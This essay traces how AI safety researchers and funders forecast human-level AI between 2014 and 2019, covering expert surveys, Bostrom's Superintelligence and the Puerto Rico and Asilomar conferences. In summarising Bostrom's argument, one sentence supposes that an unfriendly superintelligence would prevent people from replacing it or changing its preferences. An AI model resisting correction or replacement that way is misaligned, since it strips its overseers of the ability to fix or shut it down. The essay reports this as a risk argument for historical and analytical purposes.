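# How the AI safety and effective altruism community reasoned about AI timelines, 2014 to 2019

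## What was being forecast, and by whom

An AI timeline is a belief about when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Researchers have published timelines for most of the field's history. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That year the statistician I. J. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. The *Timeline of AI timelines*, an online chronology, lists both forecasts, neither of which came true.

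Between 2014 and 2019, the question of when very capable AI would arrive became a practical one for a small community of researchers, funders and writers. They thought such AI could do enormous harm, perhaps even cause human extinction, and they had to decide what to fund and what to work on. Someone who expected it in ten years would want to back people who could do useful safety work immediately, while someone who expected it in eighty could train students and build up an academic field, or decide that the money would do more good in another cause.

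### The organisations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* page lists its founders as Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky. For several years MIRI's staff mostly wrote and spoke about the dangers of AI. In 2013 it took its present name and, according to Open Philanthropy, which later funded it, turned mainly to very theoretical technical research. Yudkowsky's blog posts on reasoning, decision theory and AI led, by MIRI's account, to the creation of LessWrong, a web forum where much of the argument about timelines took place.

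Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. Its early work was mostly on the ethics of human enhancement. Anders Sandberg, a long-serving member, dates its turn towards AI to 2011 (Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*). Bostrom had started a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI had outgrown the rest. FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. FHI closed in April 2024 after a long dispute with its faculty.

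Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, which started as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) explains the change.

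AI Impacts, a research project, published much of the period's work on forecasting human-level AI, most of it by Katja Grace and Paul Christiano. The Future of Life Institute organised conferences in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar, California, in 2017. 80,000 Hours advised people on which careers would do the most good.

Effective altruism shares that last aim. It is a movement that tries to work out how a given amount of money or effort can help others most, and it overlapped with AI safety in people, ideas and funding. According to the EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute* page, the institute helped start both, and Open Philanthropy had given the institute more than $20 million by July 2022.

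### What the terms meant

Respondents to expert surveys were usually asked to forecast high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. Some writers expand the abbreviation as "human-level machine intelligence", and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) uses it for both. In a survey of 2012 to 2013, HLMI meant AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. A 2016 survey used a far stricter definition, under which unaided machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

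Luke Muehlhauser, who led MIRI before joining Open Philanthropy, tried to pin the looser version down. As Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, proposed, an HLMI might be a machine that can

- do 95 percent of the occupations on the US government's list,
- match the median worker paid to do each one,
- learn the job in six months or less, and
- cost no more than 10,000 times as much as that worker.

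Under the last condition, a machine that replaced a $50-an-hour worker at $500,000 an hour would count, even though no employer would buy it, because the definition is about what machines can do. Readers with other concerns can change the conditions. For effects on the job market, Muehlhauser suggested asking when machines could replace median workers in 70 percent of occupations at the same cost as a human. For loss of control, it might be better to ask when machines could perform at the 90th percentile in a handful of occupations, such as AI research, computer security and negotiation, regardless of cost. There is no reason to expect these three events to happen at the same time.

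Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually meant AI able to do any intellectual task a human can, though people used the term loosely. Transformative AI was Open Philanthropy's term for AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Superintelligence meant an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all domains of interest. Takeoff meant the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence.

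A forecaster in 2015 who thought AI would automate office and laboratory work well before plumbing might have expected transformative AI in 2040, because automated research would be enough to remake the economy. The same forecaster might have expected HLMI in the 2012 sense in 2045, when machines could handle most professions, AGI in 2055, when they could do the last remaining intellectual tasks, and superintelligence in 2060. HLMI in the 2016 sense might have come last, in 2070, because "every task" includes plumbing, and machines would have to do it more cheaply than a human plumber. This forecaster could therefore answer "when will we get human-level AI?" with 2045, 2055 or 2070 without being inconsistent.

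Different definitions can explain some gaps between forecasts, but not all of them, so the explanation needs an argument. The blogger Peter (2017), in *Do AI Experts Exist?*, pointed to a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at all tasks within 45 years, and the same chance that all human jobs would be automated within 120. It is hard to see why automating all jobs would take another 75 years once machines could do every task better than humans.

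### How to read a timeline

A single year leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. A cumulative probability curve gives a fuller account by showing, for each year, the probability that the event will have happened by the end of that year. The curve never falls, but it need not reach 100 percent, because the event may never happen.

Surveys usually collect a few points on the curve from each person. As Adamczewski (2024) describes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, the analyst then fits a continuous distribution to each person's answers and combines the distributions. Both steps take judgement, so the smooth line in a published chart partly depends on the analyst's choices.

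Forecasters usually give the years by which they think AI has a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of arriving. The 50 percent year is the median date. In 2021, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, gave transformative AI more than a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. The median date is 2060, but this is not a prediction that AI will arrive in that year. If the first figure is treated as exactly 10 percent, 40 points of probability fall between 2036 and 2060, and about 17 more between 2060 and 2100. The remaining third covers everything later, including never, so this forecast has no 90 percent date within the century.

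If transformative AI has not arrived by 2036, fifteen years after the forecast, and nothing else has changed Karnofsky's mind, his probability of seeing it by 2060 should fall from 50 percent to (0.50 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or about 44 percent.

Two people can give the same median date for an AI milestone and still disagree about how likely it is to come much earlier or later. Suppose both say 2050, but one puts the 10 and 90 percent points at 2045 and 2055 and the other at 2025 and 2150. In 2015, the second person sees a 10 percent chance that the milestone arrives within ten years. The first doesn't expect the chance to reach 10 percent for thirty years, and so has less reason for urgency.

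An interval on its own is harder to use because it doesn't show how the remaining probability is split between earlier and later dates. In 2015 Muehlhauser gave a 70 percent confidence interval of roughly 10 to 120 years for HLMI, and admitted that on another day the answer might have been 15 to 90. Splitting the remaining 30 percent evenly would put 15 percent on HLMI arriving within ten years, but in the same report Muehlhauser "confidently" predicted that it would not come that soon. Most of the 30 percent was presumably on dates more than 120 years away.

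None of this determines the speed of takeoff. The arrival date determines how long people have to prepare for human-level AI, and the speed of takeoff determines how long they then have before AI far surpasses them. Yudkowsky expected a fast takeoff, while Grace argued for a slow passage through the human range. Respondents to the survey of 2012 to 2013 were somewhere in between, giving a 10 percent chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI and a 75 percent chance within thirty, as summarised in Grace (2014), *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*. A late arrival with a fast takeoff allows decades of preparation but almost no time to fix mistakes afterwards, while an early arrival with a slow takeoff allows little preparation but much more time to fix mistakes.

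The two questions overlap in the choice of when takeoff begins. AI does not improve evenly across occupations, so by the time a machine reaches human level at the last job on Muehlhauser's list, it will probably be far beyond human level at many of the others. A demanding definition of HLMI therefore makes takeoff start later and the remaining distance to superintelligence look short. Some disagreement about takeoff speed may arise because people measure it from different starting points.

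### What the community inherited in 2014

The best-known study of past forecasts was *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). Stuart Armstrong was at FHI and Kaj Sotala at MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. The institute's researchers had collected 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, of which 95 gave some date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint where the predictor had given a range. He and Sotala then used the years to test two popular theories about why such predictions go wrong.

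Armstrong and Sotala's data did not support the Maes-Garreau law, the theory that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases, and in only 12 of those did the predicted date fall within five years of it.

The other theory is that people always predict AI about twenty years ahead, which is soon enough to make their work seem relevant but too far off for them to be embarrassed if they are wrong. The predictions fit this theory better. Of the 62 that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there was no sign that expertise improved the predictions.

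That conclusion became a standard reason to ignore AI researchers' predicted dates, but it was based on a misread spreadsheet. Grace explained the problem in 2016 in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* The public dataset had a column for how each person had reached their prediction, but none for whether they were an expert. One possible entry was "expert authority", which seems to have meant an appeal to expert intuition without further reasons. Exactly 62 predictions had that entry. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec, Rodney Brooks and others were therefore counted as experts when they relied on intuition and as non-experts when they gave an argument. Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made a mistake.

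Armstrong then grouped the predictors by background. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54 percent of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47 percent for futurists, 27 percent for other AI researchers and 13 percent for everyone else. The data are thin, and the differences in dates don't prove differences in skill. AGI researchers might be better at predicting AGI than other AI researchers, or they might have entered the field because they were optimists.

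The clustering largely remained after the correction, at least outside the "everyone else" group. But only about a third of the supposed expert predictions fell in the popular ten-year band, and Armstrong and Sotala called this weak evidence. More troubling, in the cleaned-up data described in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, predictions from before and after 2000 put AI a similar number of years away. If forecasters had been tracking real progress towards a fixed goal, the later predictions should have left fewer years. Muehlhauser offered an explanation that doesn't depend on self-interest: people with no idea when a technology will arrive may say 10 to 50 years, because they can't see how it would arrive sooner and a later date sounds overconfident.

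Armstrong and Sotala also had an argument that didn't depend on the spreadsheet. Psychologists who study expertise find that experts do well on repetitive tasks with quick feedback, and someone forecasting human-level AI gets neither. People are also fairly good at predicting "grind", meaning work that can be finished with enough labour and money, but poor at predicting insight. They noted that mathematicians seldom tried to guess when someone would settle the Riemann hypothesis, which was at least a well-understood problem. A forecaster who extrapolates from computing power to a date for AI is assuming that only grind remains, and has to defend that assumption.

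The other main work the community inherited was MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013), an essay by Muehlhauser, who was then running the institute. It appeared in a week when several journalists wrote about the subject, one of whom predicted AI as smart as humans in 2040. Muehlhauser doubted most of the available forecasting methods. He thought expert surveys probably over-sampled optimists. Hardware trends left out software, which seemed to be the real bottleneck, and software progress was uneven and hard to measure. A single large event could also throw off any forecast spanning decades: the end of Moore's law (the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip), a social collapse, a breakthrough in neuroscience, or a tipping point in the incentives to develop AI.

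Grace summarized the resulting advice as not to be confident either that human-level AI would take less than 30 years or that it would take more than a hundred. By 2015 Muehlhauser thought one of the listed disruptions might already have been under way when the essay was posted. The AI scientist Stuart Russell was arguing that AI products had become good enough that small improvements were worth large sums, and that industry had probably invested more in five years than governments had since the field began.

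Wide uncertainty was a defensible answer in 2013, but funders choosing between grants and students choosing doctorates needed something narrower. Over the next six years the community tried to provide it by surveying experts, polling conference participants, listing problems AI had yet to solve, comparing computers with brains and studying sudden jumps in other technologies. Some members also made private forecasts, and after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go, many tried to work out what the result meant.

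## How Bostrom's Superintelligence treated the date

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) did not claim that dangerous AI must be close. In the preface, Bostrom called a big breakthrough in AI "somewhat likely" this century and wrote that no part of his argument required one to be near or its date to be predictable. Newspaper coverage of the dangers of advanced AI, prompted that year by the book and by warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, could easily leave readers thinking that dangerous AI must be close.

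Only the first two chapters deal with timing and possible routes to superintelligence. The other thirteen are mostly about what happens afterwards, and they contain the main argument. It has two premises. Controlling a machine much smarter than people looks very difficult, and there would probably be only one attempt, because an unfriendly superintelligence would stop anyone from replacing it or changing its preferences. Neither premise includes a date. Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, explained the link to timing in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). He and Bostrom both expected HLMI later than AI scientists tended to, but they thought that making it safe would probably take several decades of research and coordination. If that work takes forty years, it has to start soon even if HLMI is fifty years away.

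The argument does need some premise about time. If everyone knew that superintelligence was a thousand years off, the difficulty of controlling it would be no reason to act in 2014. Bostrom needed only a weak premise, because he thought the prospect would deserve the utmost seriousness even if its probability were only moderately small. In keeping with this, at the end of the book he mainly recommended doing strategic analysis and building up a base of capable, well-motivated donors and researchers, since both would help in a wide range of scenarios. He thought the actual implementation of safety methods was "not so relevant today".

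### The convenient distance of twenty years

Bostrom also suspected that people predict AI about twenty years ahead because that distance suits them. He called two decades "a sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change" because it leaves time for a string of breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe. Shorter forecasts are easier to check, because a technology that will have a big impact in five or ten years is usually in limited use already, and one that will reshape the world within fifteen probably exists as a laboratory prototype. Twenty years may also be about what remains of the forecaster's career, which limits the harm a wrong prediction can do to their reputation.

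The habit was not universal. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field how long human-level AI would take. Their answers were split fairly evenly among 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, so the famous early optimists may have been a minority.

Bostrom's 2014 book contains no forecast like the one in his earlier essay *How long before superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 2006), which was written before the turn of the century and later published in a journal. The essay made the case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century. Much of its argument compared the brain's processing power with the growth of computer hardware, and Bostrom wrote that processor speed was then doubling every eighteen months.

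Nor does it treat the failed predictions as evidence that AI is far away. They suggest that AI researchers know less about timing than they think, but Bostrom pointed out that this cuts both ways, since researchers might be overestimating the time left as well as underestimating it. (Bostrom's own extrapolation for Go, which had programs beating the world champion in about a decade, turned out too slow.)

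### The survey of 2012 to 2013

For numbers, Bostrom relied on a survey run with the philosopher Vincent Müller. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe how they invited about 550 people from four groups:

- PT-AI: participants in a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI, mostly theorists and often sceptical of claims that progress would be easy.
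- AGI: participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence in December 2012, mostly technical people who wanted the field to pursue general AI directly.
- EETN: members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers.
- TOP100: the hundred most-cited living authors in AI, older than the average academic and often based in the United States.

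This survey used the looser definition of HLMI, which requires a machine to match a typical human in "most human professions". Müller and Bostrom coined "high-level machine intelligence" to avoid the phrase "human-level", which they found elusive and likely to provoke resistance. Bostrom changed it back to "human-level" in his book. He and Müller later conceded that they perhaps should have specified whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do.

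Respondents first chose from a list the research approaches that might contribute most to HLMI, partly so that they would think about what building it would involve before they gave a date. About 48 percent chose cognitive science, 40 percent artificial neural networks, and a third "other methods" that were still completely unknown. They then gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent probability of HLMI existing, assuming that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". They could pick any year up to 5000, or tick "never".

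Respondents also estimated how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years and within 30 years of HLMI. This is a lower bar than the book's definition of superintelligence, which covers virtually all domains of interest. The table gives the response rates and the median answers.

| Group | Replies | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date | Superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years |
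|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% | 90% |
| EETN | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% | 55% |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% | 50% |
| Combined | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% | 75% |

The last question was about the long-term effect on humanity. Respondents gave an average 18 percent chance of an existential catastrophe, with the AGI group at 24 percent and the most-cited authors at 8 percent.

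Two errors about this survey have circulated. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* lists a response rate of 43 percent for PT-AI, but 43 is the number of people who replied. It also cites Bostrom's book for TOP100 dates of 2022, 2040 and 2075, and AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* gives the same dates. The correct dates are 2024, 2050 and 2070, which appear in the paper and in both the 2014 hardcover and 2016 paperback of the book. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which used the survey's HLMI as a milestone for its own forecasting, correctly cites 2024 as the group's 10 percent date. The wrong dates match the combined row, so somebody probably copied the wrong line.

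The slip is worse than a two-year error because it also moves the most-cited researchers' 50 percent date from 2050 to 2040. This obscures the AGI group's influence on the combined result. That group supplied 72 of the 170 replies and had a median 50 percent date of 2040. The other three groups had medians between 2048 and 2050, but the combined median was 2040. The 2050 date better represents what established AI researchers thought in 2013.

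### Who answered, and how carefully

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI and a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, refused to take part, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". He thought any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. If people who share that opinion don't respond, the remaining answers will lean early. Müller and Bostrom tried to check for this by picking 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and pressing them by personal email to answer. Three did so. The two from TOP100 expected HLMI earlier than their group's mean and median, and the one from PT-AI expected it earlier than the mean but later than the median.

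Müller and Bostrom reported finding no support for the worry, though they admitted that the sample was too small for confidence. This was barely a test, because 25 of the 28 still didn't answer, and anyone as firm as Dreyfus would be among them.

Optimists may also be more likely to enter the field. In *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, Grace compared the public predictions of AGI researchers with those of other AI researchers, and estimated that this bias probably shifted the median by no more than a few decades, but could plausibly be that large. A shift of that size would be substantial for a median only 27 years away. On the other hand, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson complained that his colleagues had grown so protective of the field's respectability that they avoided ambitious claims, which could make their stated dates later.

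Respondents also answered quickly. Müller and Bostrom had told them in the invitation that the form would take only a few minutes. They included the opening question about research approaches to encourage some thought, but their main reply to this concern was that they wanted to gauge perceptions, "not to get well-founded predictions". This is a fair defence of the survey, but well-founded predictions were much of what readers wanted from it.

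*Superintelligence Reading Group 2* describes a small poll by the economist Robin Hanson that shows how much the answers depended on the question. Hanson asked roughly ten researchers how far their own part of AI had moved towards human-level ability in the past twenty years. Most said 10 percent of the way or less, which at a steady pace implies at least about two centuries in total.

Bostrom reassured readers that the results agreed with other surveys. But the comparable surveys had mostly sampled similar groups, such as 21 people at an AGI conference in 2009 and 35 at a conference in Oxford in 2011. Müller and Bostrom also obtained very different, unpublished results from a 2006 meeting at Dartmouth College for the field's fiftieth anniversary. There, 50 of 123 voters said it would take more than fifty years for machines to be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence,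 and another 50 said it would never happen. Simulating every aspect of human intelligence is more demanding than HLMI, and many of the voters may not have been AI experts, so this poll doesn't refute the later one, but it does make the agreement between surveys less impressive.

### Bostrom's correction

Bostrom drew from this what he called a weak conclusion, that human-level machine intelligence had "a fairly sizeable chance of being developed by mid-century" and a non-trivial chance of coming considerably sooner or much later.

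He also thought the respondents gave too little probability to late dates. Their combined medians leave a 10 percent chance that HLMI will not exist by 2075. Bostrom thought 10 percent was too low even for 2100, still assuming no major disruption to science. He therefore gave more probability to dates after 2100 than Nilsson, whose 10, 50 and 90 percent dates of 2030, 2050 and 2100 he considered representative of many experts.

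Bostrom cited a survey but disagreed with part of it, for two reasons. He said that AI researchers have typically underestimated how hard it is to make a system work reliably in the real world, and overestimated the advantages of their own projects. He also said that forecasters in general are overconfident, and in an endnote he proposed widening the intervals to correct for this.

Overconfidence alone can't justify the correction, because widening an interval moves probability to early dates as well as late ones, and Bostrom adjusted only the late end. The one-sided change also needs support from the researchers' track record, which is mixed. In the same passage, Bostrom noted that people who said machines would "never" do some task had repeatedly been proved wrong.

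The survey supports the correction better than these reasons do. For the 90 percent date, 28 of the 170 respondents ticked "never", and Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of the averages. Counting them as later than any year would push the median past 2075. Even without them, the mean was 2183.

Another problem with reading a row of medians as one person's forecast is that averaging the respondents' probabilities would probably give different numbers. About half of those who gave a date put the probability of HLMI by 2075 at 90 percent or higher, but they can exceed 90 by at most ten points. The others can fall short by much more, and the people who ticked "never" don't reach 90 at all. The average is therefore very likely below 90 percent, as Bostrom thought the probability should be. Similarly, nobody can put the probability of HLMI by 2022 below zero, but some respondents can put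 it far above 10 percent, so the average was probably higher than 10. This reasoning supports more probability on early dates as well as late ones, but Bostrom did not add any to the early dates.

Bostrom's correction mattered little to a funder in 2014 because it didn't change the 10 and 50 percent dates. His other disagreement with the respondents mattered more. He gave a higher probability than they did to superintelligence arriving soon after HLMI, for reasons that come from the later chapters on takeoff and don't depend on the survey.

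### Repeating evolution on a computer

Bostrom also considered evidence from evolution, which didn't depend on anyone's opinion. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1976 that engineers can plan ahead, so they should be able to produce human intelligence much faster than blind evolution did, and that this should give "great confidence" of success in short order. Bostrom disagreed, because engineers have matched evolution at flight but are far behind it at self-repair and immune defence. He thought evolution at best puts an upper limit on how hard intelligence is to design, and that limit could be well beyond present engineering.

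One version of the argument is specific enough to calculate. Suppose programmers simply reran evolution on a computer, mutating and selecting simulated creatures until an intelligent one appeared. Bostrom estimated the cost as follows:

1. Only the evolution of nervous systems counts, which took less than a billion years. Programmers don't need to reinvent metabolism.
2. The world holds about 10¹⁹ insects. At 100,000 neurons each, as in a fruit fly, they have 10²⁴ neurons between them. Allowing for other animals raises this to 10²⁵.
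3. Simulating one neuron in real time takes about 1,000 FLOPS (arithmetic operations per second) with a very simple model and 1.2 million with a realistic one. Still more detail could multiply the realistic figure by up to 10,000, while cruder models could divide the simple one by up to 1,000.
4. Squeezing a billion years into one year of computing multiplies everything by 10⁹.

Bostrom's result was 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS, though the listed inputs give about 10³⁴ at the bottom, so the printed lower figure is a thousand times too low. The fastest supercomputer of 2013, China's Tianhe-2, ran at 3.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS. Computers were becoming ten times more powerful about every 6.7 years. At that rate, closing the gap would take about 97 years for the bottom of the printed range and 184 for the top.

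*Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, from the same online discussion of the book, added that about $500 billion would buy roughly 10²⁰ FLOPS for a year, 10 to 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) too little. Thirty-five more years of hardware progress would still leave a gap of 5 to 15 orders of magnitude.

So brute-force evolution was very unlikely to produce HLMI by mid-century. The estimate establishes little else, because nobody would do it by brute force. Evolution wasn't directed at intelligence, and much of it went into other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems. A programmer could avoid much of this waste, which Bostrom said might reduce the computation needed by five, ten or twenty-five orders of magnitude. A reduction of twenty-five would lower the bottom of the range to a million operations per second, which home computers passed decades ago.

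The estimate could also be far too low. Anyone who asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve must live on a planet where it did evolve, however rare such planets are. If intelligence evolves on only one in 10³⁰ of the planets where simple life begins, programmers might have to rerun evolution 10³⁰ times to produce it. Biologists can partly correct for this bias by studying abilities that evolved several times independently, but Bostrom concluded that evolutionary arguments could not meaningfully constrain either the difficulty of HLMI or its date.

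### Copying a brain

In whole brain emulation, technicians would slice and scan a preserved human brain, software would reconstruct its network of neurons from the images, and a powerful computer would run the result. This requires better microscopes, image processing and hardware, and good models of individual neurons, but no theory of how intelligence works. A forecaster can therefore judge separately how far each technology has to go. Sandberg and Bostrom had done this in a 2008 roadmap, and thought the necessary capabilities might be available around mid-century, with a large margin of uncertainty.

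In 2014 nobody had emulated even the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, although biologists had mapped all their connections by the mid-1980s. The map wasn't enough because it didn't show how strong the connections were, or which ones excited and which inhibited. Bostrom was confident that human brain emulation would not succeed within about fifteen years, because several technologies it required did not yet exist.

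That sets an earliest date for only one route, whole brain emulation. Emulation also makes it less likely that HLMI will never arrive, because it could still work if AI researchers failed to find the right ideas. But it is doubtful how far emulation can be relied on for this. In the Müller and Bostrom survey, 46 percent of the AGI group picked it as one of the approaches that might contribute most to HLMI, but none of the most-cited AI authors did.

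Bostrom could not rule out that AI built from scratch would arrive within fifteen years. He thought it likely that somebody could in principle write a "seed AI", a program able to improve its own design, on an ordinary personal computer. Only the right insight was missing, and he thought it conceivable, though unlikely, that someone would have it in the near future.

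## Panels and polls at the Puerto Rico and Asilomar conferences

Müller and Bostrom had surveyed AI researchers with a form that took a few minutes to fill in. The Future of Life Institute instead invited leading researchers to spend several days with the people who worried most about AI, in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and at Asilomar in January 2017. Journalists and authors took forecasts from both conferences, though neither was mainly a forecasting exercise.

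### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The physicist Max Tegmark founded the institute in 2014 with four others, including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tegmark (2017) recalls in *Life 3.0* that until then, many AI researchers who worried about long-term risks hesitated to say so for fear of looking alarmist. The founders wanted to end the bickering over how worried to be and get researchers to agree on safety work that could start right away.

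The organizers gave the meeting the least alarming title they could think of, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". It took place in San Juan from 2 to 5 January. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015), the media were excluded and nobody could share another person's talk or statements without permission. Tegmark had seen how reporters could treat the subject a few months earlier, when Elon Musk spoke at MIT for an hour about space exploration and then answered one off-topic question with a remark about AI and "summoning the demon". Most outlets reported only that remark.

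The caption to the group photograph names 79 people, including Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of DeepMind, Stuart Russell, and Tom Dietterich, the president of the main American AI association. Also there were Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Grace and Christiano, who were among the people who had written most about timelines.

On the evening of 4 January Tegmark moderated a panel on superintelligence. The panellists were Yudkowsky, Musk, Bostrom, Legg, Richard Mallah of the institute, the AI researchers Murray Shanahan and Bart Selman, and Vernor Vinge, who coined the term "singularity". Tegmark's account lists the panellists but gives none of their views on dates, and is mostly about what followed, when Musk promised $10 million for AI safety research. About 300 teams applied for grants and 37 received them. Almost everyone at the conference also signed an open letter supporting such research,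 which did not require them to agree on when human-level AI would arrive.

### A median of 2045, or 2055

The institute also polled the AI researchers at the meeting on when human-level AI would arrive. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, their median answer was 2045, and some of them guessed hundreds of years or more. *Life 3.0* describes the same poll in almost the same words but gives the median as 2055. Shortform's summary of the book, *What's superintelligent AI?*, repeats 2055.

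Neither version explains the difference. The dates they give are thirty and forty years after the conference. Since both are round numbers, someone may have made a mistake in copying or converting the answers, but that doesn't show which version is right. It would be best to give both when citing the poll.

The institute doesn't give the question's wording, the number of people who answered, or the dates they would have given for a 10 or 90 percent chance. It describes such polls in general as asking how many years it will take until we have human-level AI "with at least 50% probability". In the book, Tegmark defines human-level AI as the ability to do any cognitive task at least as well as humans, which is harder to meet than the "most human professions" standard in Müller and Bostrom's survey. It is unclear whether the voters in San Juan saw that definition.

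Both years are close to 2050, the median answer among the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey. Small polls of this sort vary a lot, so this agreement is weaker support than it looks. In the list compiled by AI Impacts, two small conference polls, in 2009 and 2011, had medians of 2040 and 2050, while a 2005 poll of 26 people with a technology background had a median of 2085.

Some of that variation is bound to be chance. Suppose 25 researchers voted in San Juan. Even if they had been a random sample of the field, a 95 percent confidence interval for the field's median would run from the 8th-earliest answer to the 18th. When answers range from decades to centuries, those two answers could easily be decades apart.

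And they weren't a random sample. Tegmark had phoned a large number of researchers to assemble a critical mass that would attract the rest, and those who came had agreed to spend several days on the future of AI. A larger poll from early 2017 suggests how much the choice of respondents can matter. Toby Walsh, an AI professor who had just been at the second conference, collected 849 responses, and AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey* gives the medians:

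| Group | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Non-experts | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

Walsh asked about the same milestone as Müller and Bostrom, which was probably easier than the one the guests in San Juan were asked about. Walsh's AI experts still gave a later date than those guests, whichever year is correct. The experts and non-experts in Walsh's survey answered the same question within a few weeks of each other, and their dates were 22 years apart.

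### What the institute concluded from the poll

The institute cited the poll as evidence that leading experts disagree, "so we simply don't know", and didn't use the median as a forecast. It called it a myth that superhuman AI will certainly arrive this century, and also a myth that it certainly won't, and used the poll to argue against both.

The institute cited the founders of the field as an example of forecasters who were too optimistic. In the 1950s they proposed that ten men could make a significant advance on language, abstraction or self-improvement in a single summer. Its example of a forecaster who was too pessimistic was Ernest Rutherford, who called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction. Anecdotes like these are easy to find for either side and can't show which mistake is more common, but they do count against certainty.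 Some people did claim to be certain. In December 2014 the roboticist Rodney Brooks told Tegmark that human-level AI would not arrive in Tegmark's lifetime, and when Tegmark asked by email whether he was perhaps only 99 percent sure, Brooks replied that he was 100 percent sure.

A third myth was that people who worry about superhuman AI think it is only a few years away. According to the institute, most of those on record expected it to take at least decades but, like Bostrom, thought that making it safe might take as long. The institute wrote that it is smart to start now unless we are 100 percent sure that superhuman AI won't come this century. Taken literally, that would justify spending money on almost anything. Its comparison with home insurance is more careful. People buy a modest policy because the chance of a fire is "non-negligible", even if they don't think a fire is likely.

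The institute asks how long it will take until machines *greatly exceed* human intelligence, but the polls it cites are about when machines will *match* it. A reader who wants a date for superintelligence has to add the time between the two, which Tegmark asked about at the next conference.

### The Asilomar panel

The follow-up conference took place at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, in the first week of January 2017, ten months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go. About 150 people came. The 2015 sessions had stayed private, but this time the institute filmed many of the sessions and published the recordings where the speakers agreed.

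The programme, which Conn (2017) reproduces in *Beneficial AI 2017*, had separate sessions on the arrival of human-level AI and on its consequences. The session on the morning of Saturday 7 January covered whether human-level AI would happen, "and if so, when and how?" Its panel included Yann LeCun of Facebook, Yoshua Bengio, and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI. The main panel of the afternoon session, "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?", was asked what would follow "if we succeed in building human-level AGI".

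Tegmark moderated the afternoon panel of nine: Bostrom, Hassabis, Musk, Russell, Selman, Tallinn, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the philosopher David Chalmers and the writer Sam Harris. He began with quick questions that they could answer "yes", "no" or "it's complicated".

According to a New York Times report, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018), everyone who was asked whether superintelligence is possible said yes except Musk. He said no and got a laugh, because everyone there knew he thought it was both possible and dangerous.

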